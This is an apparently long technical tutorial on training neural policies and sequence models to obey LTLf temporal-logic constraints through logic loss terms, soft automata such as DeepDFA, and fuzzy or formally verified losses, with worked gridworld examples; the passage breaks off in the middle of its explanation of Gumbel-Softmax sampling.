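# Training neural policies to obey temporal-logic constraints with loss terms and automaton modules

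## What a temporal-logic constraint asks of a policy

A temporal-logic constraint is a rule about a whole course of behaviour, such as "never enter a hazard and eventually reach the goal", written in a formal language so that a computer can check it. Software engineers have used temporal logic to specify and verify programs since the late 1970s, and researchers now use the same kind of rule to train neural networks that control robots and other agents. One of the two main methods adds a term to the training loss, the number that training reduces, so that the loss rises when the network's behaviour is likely to break the rule. The other attaches an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the agent's progress on the rule, and gives its state to the network as an extra input. Both methods start from a formula and, usually, an equivalent automaton.

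### From behaviour to a trace

A policy is the function that chooses an agent's next action from what the agent has observed; here it is a neural network. An episode is one run of the agent from start to finish, and its trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in that run. Trajectories contain values such as grid coordinates and joint angles, which are awkward to write rules about, so temporal logic uses propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a single time step, such as "the agent is on a bomb cell". The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which a labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that hold there. Applying that function at every step turns the trajectory into a trace. If the agent starts on an ordinary cell, moves to another and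 then reaches a goal, the trace is { }, { }, {goal}, or empty-empty-goal for short.

The formula applies only to the trace. Two routes through different cells count as the same behaviour if their traces agree, and a trajectory that crosses a bomb can still satisfy the formula if the labelling function misses the bomb. Someone has to write this function for each environment. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses an extractor that turns each time step into a list of zeros and ones, one per proposition. In the paper's experiments the extractor reads only the state, though the same design could also read actions.

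The running example is their test environment, ColourBomb, a gridworld they take from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent moves left, right, up or down among cells that include walls, bombs and goals. It receives a small negative reward for every step, a positive reward for reaching a goal and a negative reward for reaching a bomb. Reaching a goal or a bomb ends the episode. The propositions *bomb* and *goal* are enough to describe the environment here.

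### Why one step is not enough

A limit on motor torque is easy to check one step at a time, but "reach the goal while avoiding hazards" has to be checked over the whole episode. As Ansarifard and colleagues point out, a policy breaks this rule if it briefly steps on a hazard and then reaches the goal, or if it stays safe for the whole episode but never reaches the goal. Knowing that an agent is on a goal cell isn't enough to tell whether the episode satisfies the rule, because the answer also depends on where the agent went earlier.

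Reward enforces such a rule poorly unless the designer is careful. Standard reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards over an episode (often with later rewards discounted). Suppose a policy moving through a grid loses 1 point for each step and 3 points for hitting a bomb, which does not end the episode. A shortcut across a bomb that saves five steps then earns 2 points more than the safe route, so the policy with the highest return takes the shortcut, even though the rule forbids hitting bombs. The designer can raise the penalty until this stops happening, but the penalty needed depends on how many steps a bomb can save, which depends on the map.

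A reward for "visit the red cell, then the green one" also has to depend on the agent's history, because its current position does not show whether it has already visited the red cell. Manganaris and colleagues argue more generally that reward functions and demonstrations lack the expressive power to define such tasks formally and concisely. They also point to reward hacking, where a policy scores well in a way its designer did not intend.

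A network that learns by imitation can also break the rule, because it is trained to predict the next step in recorded trajectories and its loss averages the prediction error over all the steps. One bad prediction in fifty barely changes that average, but if it puts the agent on a bomb, it breaks the rule for the entire episode. A network that imitates accurately will also walk onto bombs if the recorded agents did. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*, which is about predicting how business processes will continue, Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which deep networks failed to satisfy even basic logical constraints. They attribute these failures to training solely on data, with nothing in the training objective that represents the constraint.

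ColourBomb already penalises bombs and rewards reaching goals, so the policy with the best return would also keep the rule. Ansarifard and colleagues first trained two transformer networks on it without any logic term, and neither came close to that policy. The Decision Transformer, which picks actions from past states, past actions and a target return, ended every test episode on a bomb. The Trajectory Transformer, which predicts whole trajectories piece by piece, hit a bomb in 64.7% of episodes and reached a goal in 1.8%. These are preliminary workshop results from one small environment with few training runs, and they show a failure of learning rather than a fault in the reward. A logic term might help there simply by adding a second, clearer signal, rather than by expressing something that reward cannot.

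### The language LTLf

Linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, is a language for rules about episodes that end. It takes its syntax from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for programs that may run forever. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, worked out what changes when the trace has a last step. The grammar is short:

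φ ::= ⊤ | ⊥ | a | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | X φ | φ₁ U φ₂

Here ⊤ and ⊥ are true and false, *a* is any proposition, ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and". The two new symbols are X, "next", and U, "until". Number the steps of a trace from 0 to *last*. The truth of a formula is always relative to a step *i*:

- *a* is true at *i* if the set of propositions at step *i* contains *a*.
- X φ is true at *i* if there is a next step (*i* < *last*) and φ is true at *i* + 1.
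- φ₁ U φ₂ is true at *i* if φ₂ is true at some step *j*, no earlier than *i* and no later than *last*, and φ₁ is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*.

"Not" and "and" work as usual. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

The two operators used most often in practice are abbreviations. "Eventually φ", written F φ, stands for ⊤ U φ, meaning that φ is true at some step from now to the end. "Always φ", written G φ, stands for ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ is true at every step from now to the end. Both include the current step. The operators can be nested, so F(red ∧ X F(green)) expresses the errand from earlier, visiting the red cell and then the green one at some later step.

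At the last step, X φ is false for every φ because there is no next step, so X(goal) and X(¬goal) are both false. LTLf also has a weak next operator, N φ, for rules that should stop applying when the episode ends. N φ is always true at the last step and otherwise behaves like X φ.

Three formulas cover most of what follows.

The invariance constraint G(¬bomb) requires that the agent is never on a bomb cell. An agent that stands still for the entire episode satisfies it, provided it didn't start on a bomb.

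**Reachability:** F(goal). The agent is on a goal cell at some step. It may cross any number of bombs on the way.

**Reach-while-safe:** G(¬bomb) ∧ F(goal). Both at once.

The literature often calls the first kind "safety" and the second "liveness". De Giacomo and Vardi consider "liveness" not fully apt on finite traces, because a liveness property is usually defined mathematically as one that no finite run can settle, and a finite run can settle F(goal). The first two kinds are complements, since a run violates G(¬bomb) exactly when it satisfies F(bomb). Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) state in *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* that the complement of every safety property is a reachability property, and vice versa.

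Ansarifard and colleagues allow reach-while-safe to be written more compactly as (¬bomb) U goal under three assumptions: a goal is terminal, a goal is never also a bomb, and the trace stops when the agent reaches a goal. Without these assumptions, the two formulas are not equivalent. For example, the trace goal-bomb satisfies the "until" version, which does not constrain what happens after the goal, but violates the original.

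### The bomb-and-goal automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a trace one step at a time, taking as input the set of propositions true at each step. It has a finite set of states *Q*, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. The DFA accepts the trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends, and rejects it otherwise. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, one that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

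For reach-while-safe the construction fits on the back of an envelope. G(¬bomb) needs two states, "no bomb so far" and "bomb entered". F(goal) also needs two, "no goal so far" and "goal reached". Running both machines side by side gives four combinations. Once the agent has entered a bomb it no longer matters whether it has reached a goal, so two of the four merge and three states remain:

| Current state | Neither proposition true | Goal, no bomb | Bomb |
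|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: goal not yet reached (start) | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₁: goal reached (accepting) | q₁ | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₂: bomb entered (failing) | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

The state q₂ is a failing state, which Mezini and colleagues define as one from which no accepting state is reachable. Every arrow out of q₂ leads back to q₂. The state q₀ is neither accepting nor failing, because the trace so far does not satisfy the formula but a continuation still could.

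Three short traces show how the machine works. The second assumes a grid where the agent continues after a bomb explodes, so it cannot occur in ColourBomb, where a bomb ends the episode.

| Trace | States, beginning with the start | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| empty-empty-goal | q₀, q₀, q₀, q₁ | accept |
| empty-bomb-goal | q₀, q₀, q₂, q₂ | reject |
| empty-empty-empty | q₀, q₀, q₀, q₀ | reject |

The machine rejects both of the last two traces, but the failures are very different for a training method. In empty-bomb-goal, the second step breaks the rule, and reaching the goal afterwards cannot undo the violation. In empty-empty-empty, no step breaks the rule, and the trace fails only because the episode ended when the agent could still have reached a goal on the fourth step.

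In *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, a paper on runtime verification (checking systems while they run), Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) assign a trace in progress one of four verdicts: permanent satisfaction, current satisfaction, current violation or permanent violation. "Permanent" means that no continuation can change the verdict. Each verdict can be found by checking which automaton states are reachable from the current one. In the bomb-and-goal automaton, q₀ is a current violation, q₁ is a current satisfaction (the agent could still step on a bomb if the episode went on) and q₂ is a permanent violation.

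Each of the simpler formulas can be decided early in only one direction. A trace currently satisfies G(¬bomb) until a bomb makes the violation permanent, so satisfaction cannot be confirmed before the trace ends. A trace currently violates F(goal) until a goal makes the satisfaction permanent. Failure cannot be confirmed before the end, and the automaton for F(goal) has no failing state. Reach-while-safe takes its failing state from G(¬bomb) and its long wait for the goal from F(goal).

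The automaton therefore needs a signal that the episode has ended. Mezini and colleagues add an explicit end-of-trace marker and two extra states, one for success and one for failure. When the automaton reads the marker, it moves from any accepting state to the success state and from any other state to the failure state, and stays there. The trace empty-empty-empty followed by the marker now ends in the failure state, though the automaton still registers the failure only at the end. A trace without a marker counts as a violation, which matters for networks that generate their own trajectories, because they can reach their length limit without producing the marker. Ansarifard and colleagues likewise extend their automata to accept only traces with the marker.

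A three-state DFA is easy to build, but in the worst case the time to build a DFA grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. Aminof and colleagues report that growth is often much slower in practice, and that the automata grow only polynomially for the patterns of Declare, a widely used catalogue of process rules. Winkler and colleagues compared an automaton-based monitor with one that rewrites the formula step by step and never builds the full automaton. The second handled 18% more of the benchmarks because the first ran out of time on large formulas. Monitors can therefore avoid building the full automaton, but according to Mezini and colleagues, all existing methods that put LTLf into neural training go through one, and training directly on the formula is still an open problem.

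### Behaviour that never ends, and real-valued signals

A DFA accepts or rejects a trace based on the state in which the trace ends, so it can't be used for infinite traces. The usual tool for those is a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices, G F(office₁) ∧ G F(office₂). Their automaton has three states in a cycle and returns to its accepting state each time the robot completes a round of visits to both offices, so it accepts the trace if the robot continues these rounds forever.

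The same formula has a different meaning in LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace "always eventually φ" is equivalent to "φ is true at the last step", because no steps follow the last one. The patrol formula would then require the robot to finish the episode in both offices at once. A formula copied from the infinite-trace literature into an episodic task can change meaning in this way, so it needs checking.

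Signal temporal logic (STL) is a different extension that deals with quantities. Each basic statement compares a real-valued function of the state with a threshold, and the temporal operators carry time windows. For example, G[0,10](distance to bomb ≥ 0.5) requires the agent to stay at least half a metre from the bomb for the first ten seconds. STL can also give a trajectory a signed satisfaction margin, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Some training methods use this margin directly.

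### Learning from a fixed dataset, or by acting

How much a formula can add depends partly on where the policy gets its experience. In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts in the environment during training and learns from the results. It can walk onto a bomb, lose reward and become less likely to do it again. Such mistakes are harmless in a gridworld but may be unacceptable for a car or a surgical robot. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn only from a fixed dataset of trajectories produced by another, often unknown, policy.

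An offline learner cannot discover its violations by trial and error. Many offline algorithms also keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, because predictions about unfamiliar situations are unreliable, and this makes it harder to move away from bad behaviour in the recordings. A formula can provide information that the dataset may lack, but not information about how the environment responds to unrecorded actions. For example, reach-while-safe requires the policy to reach the goal safely, but if the data contain no safe route, the learner needs another source of information to find one.

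### Two ways into training

A developer can bring a formula into training through the loss, through the network's input, or both. The first method adds a logic loss, a term that falls as the estimated satisfaction of the formula rises, and the optimiser balances it against the ordinary loss. An ordinary DFA jumps from state to state and provides no gradient, so for LTLf this method uses a soft automaton, which holds a probability for each state. In the second method, the automaton runs alongside the agent, and the policy receives the automaton's current state with each observation. On the red-then-green errand, this state shows whether the agent has already been to the red cell. Both methods change what the policy itself does, whereas runtime enforcement blocks forbidden actions without changing the policy.

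## Making an automaton differentiable

Gradient descent calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each of the network's weights, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A DFA's verdict almost never responds to such slight changes. Suppose a network gives the second step of an episode a probability of 0.5 for an ordinary cell, 0.1 for a bomb and 0.4 for a goal. If the training code passes the most probable outcome to the bomb-and-goal automaton, the automaton reads an ordinary cell and rejects the trace. Raising the goal's probability to 0.44 and lowering the ordinary cell's to 0.46 is an improvement, but the ordinary cell is still the most probable outcome, so the automaton still rejects the trace. The verdict therefore has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Where the goal overtakes the ordinary cell, the verdict jumps from reject to accept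 and its slope is undefined.

DeepDFA removes the jump by running the automaton directly on the probabilities. Umili and Capobianco (2024) designed it to learn an unknown automaton from traces labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In the original version, the transitions are trainable probabilities, and a temperature setting pushes them towards 0 or 1 during training until the network behaves as an ordinary DFA. It beat an exact search method on automata with more than 20 states and on data with some wrong labels. Mezini and colleagues use the same structure but already have the formula, so they set the transitions from its automaton and keep them fixed, training only the network that produces the symbols.

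### The automaton as matrices

DeepDFA stores a DFA as two vectors and a set of matrices. For the bomb-and-goal automaton, with the states in the order q₀ (goal pending), q₁ (accepting) and q₂ (failing), the start vector is μ = (1, 0, 0), because every episode begins in q₀. The accepting vector is λ = (0, 1, 0), because only q₁ accepts. Each input symbol has a transition matrix T[s], with one row for each current state and a 1 in the column of the next state:

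| Current state | T[empty] | T[bomb] | T[goal] |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| q₁ | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| q₂ | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |

We run the automaton by multiplying the start vector μ by the matrix for each symbol in turn. For the trace empty-goal, μ T[empty] T[goal] = (0, 1, 0). Multiplying this by λ gives 1, so the automaton accepts. When the symbols are definite, as they are here, the matrices give the same result as the DFA.

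The same arithmetic also works when the symbol is uncertain. Let p_t(s) be the probability of symbol s at step t, and let q̃_t be a vector with the probability of each automaton state after that step. Then

q̃₀ = μ

q̃_t = Σ_s p_t(s) · (q̃_{t−1} T[s])

acceptance = q̃_last · λ

The middle line takes every possible transition at once, weighting each by the probability of its symbol. It contains only additions and multiplications, so the acceptance value has a gradient with respect to every input probability.

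For example, in a two-step episode, the probabilities of (empty, bomb, goal) might be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on the first step and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) on the second.

| After step | q₀: goal pending | q₁: accepting | q₂: failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.41 | 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |

The 0.41 is the sum of the probability that the agent is in q₀ and steps on a goal and the probability that it is already in q₁ and avoids a bomb. If the episode ends here, the acceptance probability is 0.41, and the usual loss is its negative natural logarithm, −log 0.41 ≈ 0.89. This loss is zero when acceptance is certain and grows without limit as the acceptance probability approaches zero.

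The gradient reaches both steps, so it ranks the first step's three outcomes even though acceptance is decided only at the end. With the second step held fixed, acceptance equals 0.4 times the first step's "empty" probability plus 0.9 times its "goal" probability, and "bomb" contributes nothing. Moving 0.01 of probability from bomb to goal on the first step therefore raises acceptance by 0.009, and moving it from bomb to empty raises acceptance by 0.004.

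### When the number is a probability

If the symbols on different steps are independent, 0.41 is exactly the probability of satisfying the formula. The automaton accepts three of the nine possible two-step traces: empty-goal (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32), goal-empty (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05) and goal-goal (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04). These add up to 0.41. The matrix update computes the same sum without listing the traces, which avoids a lot of computation on longer traces, since three symbols and twenty steps already allow about 3.5 billion. The result is exact only if the input probabilities are correct, so a classifier that misestimates the probability of a bomb can make the acceptance value wrong too.

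Assuming that steps are independent is plausible when a network classifies each image of a recorded sequence separately, but it is a poor assumption for a moving agent, because the cells it can reach on the second step depend on where it went on the first. It is also a poor assumption for a network that generates a sequence symbol by symbol. Mezini and colleagues write the probability of a generated trace as a product in which each symbol's probability depends on all the symbols before it, and a single list of probabilities per step loses that dependence.

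The error can be large even over two steps. If each step's probabilities stay the same but the steps depend on each other, the true probability of satisfying the formula can change. It is 0.50 if an ordinary cell always follows a first-step goal and a goal never follows a first-step bomb. It is 0.30 if a bomb always follows a first-step goal and a goal always follows a first-step bomb. The soft automaton gives 0.41 in both cases. Training methods for sequence-generating networks reduce this error by sampling whole traces, so that each step's vector is close to a single symbol. When the inputs are soft labels calculated from continuous signals, such as a smoothed distance threshold, the output is better read as a score than as a probability.

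### Preparing the automaton

Mezini and colleagues add an end-of-trace marker and two absorbing states, success and failure, which turn the three-state machine into one with five states. The marker gets its own transition matrix, and λ now has a single 1, at the success state. If the marker follows the two-step episode with certainty, the success state has probability 0.41 and the failure state 0.59. If the network gives the marker a probability of only 0.9 on the third step and an ordinary cell the other 0.1, the probability of success drops to 0.369, because a tenth of the probability is on traces that have not ended. The logic loss therefore also trains a network to end its traces. Anything after the first marker has no effect, so the training code can pad short traces and batch them with longer ones.

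The automaton also needs a transition for every symbol the network can produce, including symbols that do not occur in the formula. Mezini and colleagues use a self-loop for those missing symbols, which leaves the automaton in its current state. Each one's transition matrix is therefore the identity, like the matrix for "empty" above. If the grid also had blue cells, T[blue] would equal T[empty] and reach-while-safe would work as before.

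However, self-loops can change the meaning of a formula that contains "next". For example, G(red → X green) requires a green cell immediately after every red one, so the trace red-blue-green violates it. But an automaton with a self-loop on blue moves to "green must come next" after the red cell, stays there through the blue one, and accepts when it reads green. To keep the original meaning, the automaton must instead treat blue as a step where neither red nor green is true, which for this formula leads to a failing state. Anyone who uses the self-loop shortcut should check that extra steps don't change whether the formula holds.

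So far each step has had exactly one symbol, which is the usual assumption in business-process work and also suits ColourBomb if "empty" counts as a symbol. If several propositions can be true at once, the automaton's input is a set of propositions, and *n* propositions give 2ⁿ possible sets. Ten propositions that can occur in any combination therefore need 1,024 matrices, compared with 11 for ten mutually exclusive propositions plus "empty". The network must also supply a probability for each set. If it gives separate probabilities of 0.1 for bomb and 0.4 for goal, treating them as independent yields 0.54 for neither, 0.06 for bomb alone, 0.36 for goal alone and 0.04 for both. This adds a second independence assumption, now within a step, which would be false in ColourBomb because a cell is never both.

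### What the automaton costs

The translation is doubly exponential in the worst case, but it runs only once, before training starts. The compute and memory needed during training depend on the finished automaton. With |Q| states, each symbol's matrix has |Q|² entries, so the total storage is the number of symbols times |Q|².

Mezini and colleagues give the sizes of three automata that they built from real process logs:

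| Dataset | Rules combined | Symbols, with end marker | States | Transitions | Matrix entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC 2013 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 288 |
| Sepsis | 39 | 17 | 10 | 170 | 1,700 |
| BPIC 2020 | 56 | 52 | 13 | 676 | 8,788 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Combining 56 rules produced only 13 states, far fewer than the worst case. The 676 transitions of BPIC 2020 are 52 symbols times 13 states, so much of that number comes from the size of the vocabulary, although Mezini and colleagues take it as a sign of complex rules.

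For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same 13 states would need about 8.5 million matrix entries, nearly all of them zeros. To reduce this number, Mezini and colleagues suggest mapping every token that the formula ignores to one special symbol. This doesn't change the result, because those tokens all have the same transition matrix, so their probabilities can be added before applying it.

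For complicated rules, Mezini and colleagues suggest running a separate automaton for each conjunct. Three automata with ten states each need 30 states in total, whereas a single automaton for the conjunction could need up to 1,000. With definite symbols this is exact, since a trace satisfies the conjunction if and only if all the automata accept it. With soft automata, the acceptance values still have to be combined, which brings back an approximation. On the two-step example, the automaton for G(¬bomb) gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the one for F(goal) gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. Multiplying them gives 0.37 instead of 0.41, because it doesn't account for the fact that a step onto a goal cannot also be a step onto a bomb. Mezini and colleagues leave testing both suggestions to future work.

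Long traces are also slow to process, because each update needs the result of the one before it and graphics processors are fastest when they can handle all steps at once. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a main weakness of automaton methods. Because matrix multiplication is associative, a program can combine neighbouring steps in pairs and process the pairs in parallel. But this means multiplying whole matrices instead of a vector and a matrix, so it helps only when the automaton is small.

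### Evaluating the formula without an automaton

At least two groups have published ways to train directly on the formula, so this is less of an open problem than Mezini and colleagues suggest. One method uses fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and each logical connective a rule for combining degrees. "Always" combines the degrees from all steps with the rule for "and", and "eventually" uses the rule for "or". A program can then calculate the whole formula's degree of truth, starting from its propositions, without building an automaton.

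There are several possible rules for "and" and "or". Gödel semantics takes the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". Product semantics multiplies for "and", and uses a + b − ab for "or". Łukasiewicz semantics uses max(a + b − 1, 0) and min(a + b, 1). "Not a" is 1 − a in all three. On the two-step example they give different answers:

| Method | G(¬bomb) | F(goal) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft automaton | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
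| Gödel | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The Gödel result is closest to the automaton's here, but its gradient is the worst of the four. The final 0.40 is a copy of the second step's goal probability, so only that input has a non-zero gradient, and neither bomb probability gets any training signal from this episode.

*T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) builds on Gödel semantics. It adds a layer that evaluates the formula, then works backwards through it and adjusts the network's outputs as little as possible to make the formula true. Unlike a loss term, the layer stays in the model after training. The adjustment uses iterative local refinement, an earlier approximate algorithm. According to *Refining neural network predictions using background knowledge* (2022), the algorithm runs in linear time but can get stuck at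 a local optimum or oscillate between two.

The test task for T-ILR was to learn to recognise handwritten digits from sequences of images, where each sequence had a label for whether it satisfied a known formula but the individual images had no labels. The comparison method was a fuzzy automaton from Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo in 2023, which preceded DeepDFA. Across 20 formulas with at most two propositions, T-ILR classified 87.9% of images correctly and the automaton 84.1% when only one symbol could be true at a time. When several could be true at once, the figures were 83.7% and 76.8%.

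The difference in speed was much larger. With four overlapping symbols and sequences of up to 20 images, T-ILR trained in 10.5 minutes on average. The automaton method hit the 60-minute limit on three of five formulas and averaged 47.5 minutes with those runs counted as 60. Accuracy was poor for both, at 60.2% for T-ILR and 56.6% for the automaton method. The average time to build the automaton rose from a few seconds with three symbols to about ten minutes with four, so translation time can matter even for small alphabets when the formulas are conjunctions.

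A year later the same group compared the three fuzzy semantics on harder formulas, and Gödel semantics did badly. With two classes of image, Gödel and Product both reached 99.9% image accuracy. With eight classes, Andreoni and colleagues (2026) report 89.2% for Product, 37.6% for Łukasiewicz and 19.9% for Gödel, where guessing among eight equally common classes would score 12.5%. They attribute the Gödel result to its single non-zero gradient, which makes training depend on which image receives it. Łukasiewicz semantics fails differently, because an "always" over ten steps has a gradient only if the average degree of truth is above 0.9, which an untrained network rarely reaches. The models still judged whole sequences fairly well, at 86.2% for Gödel, so a model can score well on satisfaction while failing to recognise the propositions.

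Andreoni and colleagues say that their new method, with Product semantics, is about as accurate overall as NeSyA, an automaton method that calculates exact probabilities, and that its running time grows much more slowly than NeSyA's. Neither of their papers reports a direct comparison with the form of DeepDFA that Mezini and colleagues use, and both tested image recognition rather than policies.

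Under fuzzy semantics, logically equivalent formulas can receive different values. In ordinary LTLf, the "weak until" formula a W b is by definition equivalent to (a U b) ∨ G a. But Andreoni and colleagues give a two-step trace on which, under Product semantics, a W b has the value 0.764 and (a U b) ∨ G a has the value 0.792. A developer can therefore change the training signal by rewriting a formula in an equivalent form. A single soft automaton for the whole formula avoids this problem because its acceptance value depends only on which traces satisfy the formula.

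### Losses with machine-checked proofs

The second automaton-free route focuses on whether the loss function is correct. Errors are easy to make, particularly at the last step of a trace. In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) examined an influential 2020 method for training path-planning networks on temporal rules. They found that it applied the definitions for infinite traces to finite ones, and that its code differed from the mathematics in its own paper.

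Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot (2022) began their own approach in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*. Its propositions are comparisons between real numbers, such as "the distance to the obstacle is at least 0.1", so the loss can measure how badly a trajectory breaks a rule and needs no symbol probabilities. The loss follows the structure of the formula and uses smooth versions of "maximum" and "minimum". The smooth maximum of a and b is γ log(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ)), where γ is a small positive setting. This approaches the true maximum as γ shrinks, but is slightly too large for any positive γ. For example, at γ = 0.1 the smooth maximum of two zero losses is about 0.07. The soundness theorem is therefore that, as γ goes to zero, the loss goes to zero if and only if the trajectory satisfies the formula.

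The proofs are in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They cover the soundness of the loss and the correctness of its derivative, which training uses. Isabelle then generates the code for both, so no programmer has to translate the mathematics by hand. The proofs do not fully cover the code, because they are about real numbers and the code uses floating-point approximations. They also do not show that training will reduce the loss to zero, or that the finished network will obey the rule on a new input.

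The 2022 version trained a network to follow a demonstrated curve while avoiding a disc, visiting two points, keeping one coordinate low until the other was high enough, or meeting several such conditions together. The published results are plots of the paths before and after the logic loss was applied. According to Chevallier and colleagues (2025), this version was too inefficient for anything beyond simple examples. They rebuilt it to work on tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays that deep-learning software uses, so it can process a batch of trajectories together. In their motion-planning experiments, the network learned to satisfy the constraints.

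Verifying a loss cannot give it every property a developer might want. Three such properties are that repeating a rule changes nothing, that the grouping of rules doesn't matter, and that improving either of two equally satisfied rules always improves the total. Chevallier and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no smooth semantics can have all three. The minimum has only the first two, while multiplication has the last two but counts a repeated rule twice. The restriction applies to methods that calculate the value of "φ₁ and φ₂" from the values of φ₁ and φ₂. A single automaton for the whole conjunction works differently, which explains the gap between 0.37 and 0.41 in the example.

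It is unclear how much the third property matters in practice. Chevallier and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan concluded that the steepness of the loss influenced learning more than this property did. The collapse of Gödel semantics on eight classes suggests that, at least for long formulas, the number of inputs that receive a gradient also matters.

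## The logic loss for models that generate sequences

An autoregressive network generates a sequence one symbol at a time, and the probabilities for each symbol depend on all the symbols before it. Language models, the Trajectory Transformer and networks that predict how a business process will continue all work this way. Because the symbol probabilities are different for every path the network might take, the loss has to cover all the sequences it could generate.

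Mezini and colleagues state the aim as a probability. If P(a) is the probability that the network generates the complete sequence *a*, training should maximise

P(satisfied) = Σ P(a), summed over every sequence *a* that satisfies the formula.

Listing the sequences is feasible only for the smallest problems. The BPIC 2020 event log has 51 activities, which allow about 10¹⁷ sequences of ten steps. The matrix update in the soft automaton avoids listing them by merging all traces in the same automaton state, but that works only if those traces share the same future probabilities. For example, two routes through a grid can both leave the automaton in q₀, with the goal still pending, while the network assigns a bomb a probability of 0.01 on one route and 0.6 on the other.

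Nobody is likely to find an efficient way to compute the sum exactly, either. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, note that for these networks it is #P-hard to compute even the probability that one chosen variable is true. The problem is thus at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Practical methods therefore approximate the sum.

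### The local loss

The local loss uses the recorded sequences in the training data. At each step *t* of a recorded sequence, the training code runs the true prefix, meaning the recorded symbols before that step, through the automaton to find the current state. It then looks up where each possible next symbol would lead and adds up the network's probabilities for the symbols that lead to a failing state. If this sum is v_t and the sequence has T steps, the loss is

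L_local = (1/T) Σ_t −log(1 − v_t)

Take reach-while-safe and the recorded sequence empty-goal-end, where "end" is the end-of-trace marker. The probabilities below are made up for the example.

| True prefix | State | P(bomb) | P(end) | v_t | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | q₀ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| empty | q₀ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| empty-goal | q₁ | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

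At the first step the agent has not reached the goal, so either a bomb or the end marker would make the violation permanent. Their total probability is 0.3, so the penalty is −log 0.7 = 0.36. At the third step the agent has already reached the goal, so ending the episode is allowed and only the bomb's probability is penalized. The average of the three penalties is 0.16.

The penalty at the first step is the same however the network splits the other 0.7 between an ordinary cell and a goal. The local loss therefore discourages fatal symbols without favouring useful ones. This suits invariance constraints such as G(¬bomb), where the automaton enters a failing state at the step that breaks the rule. For F(goal), only an early end marker leads to a failing state. Mezini and colleagues give a similar example, in which activity *b* must eventually follow every *a*. At the two steps where *b* is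 still due, their network gives the end marker probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20, which produces an average loss of 0.077 over five steps. Reducing that loss makes the network less likely to stop early, but it doesn't favour *b* over any other activity.

A network can have zero local loss on every training prefix and still violate the formula. Suppose that whenever the goal is pending, the network gives all its probability to ordinary cells and none to a bomb or an early end marker. Then v_t is zero at every step, but when the network generates its own sequences, it moves through ordinary cells until the length limit without reaching the goal. The data loss would discourage this because the recorded agents did reach goals, but the logic loss would not.

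The network can also produce prefixes that are not in the recorded data. If every recorded agent passes a bomb on the left, the local loss covers only prefixes that go left. One unusual step to the right puts the network on a prefix that the loss never covered, where it might step on the bomb with high probability.

### Sampling with a usable gradient

The global loss scores sequences that the network itself generates. The simplest way to estimate P(satisfied) is to sample N sequences and compute the fraction that satisfy the formula. Like a DFA's accept-or-reject output, this fraction rarely changes when the probabilities change slightly, so it provides no usable gradient for training.

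The Gumbel-Softmax trick replaces each discrete choice of a symbol with a smooth approximation. It starts from a convenient mathematical fact: if we add random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and pick the largest result, we pick each symbol with exactly its original probability. A draw of this noise is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The trick then swaps "pick the largest" for a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

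sample = softmax((log p + G) / τ)

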